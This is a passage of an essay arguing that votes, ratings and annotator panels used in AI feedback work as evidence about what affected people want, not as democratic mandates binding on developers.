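Some civic practices lose their purpose when nobody has given the participants authority. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a rule and 510 support it. In a city, the rule passes, and the other 490 have a reason to accept it. If the 1,000 are a random sample of a model's users, the same count is an estimate with a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it doesn't establish which side is larger among all users. A developer who adopts the rule because most of the sample supported it is treating a survey like an election. The survey shows that users are almost evenly divided, which may be a reason to let each of them choose.

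High turnout can show that residents take a vote seriously, and it strengthens a council's claim to act on the result. Ratings from a million users who chose to press a button give a developer no such mandate. They may also be worse evidence than ratings from 1,000 randomly chosen users, because self-selection bias doesn't shrink as the number of ratings grows.

Developers also have no general duty to follow their annotators. If 60 out of 100 annotators prefer an answer with a dangerous drug dose, the developer should overrule them. A promise to follow them would create a duty on the questions it covers, which is why Coyne's condition of consent matters. A developer that promised to follow a panel's decision on political content would wrong the panel by ignoring that decision, even if the panel had no authority over anyone else.

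Civic practices that improve evidence are useful even without democratic authority. A representative sample gives a better estimate of what affected people want, and a bridging score can help identify answers that opposing groups would accept. Fairness also gives developers a reason to seek out people whom a model could harm, though consulting them doesn't mean they have consented.

The argument for proportional representation applies to AI feedback only in a modified form. Residents of Wieliczka could each claim an equal part of a public budget, but annotators have no comparable claim to a share of a model's behaviour. The people affected by the model's answers have a better claim, and annotators' ratings matter because they indicate what those people want.
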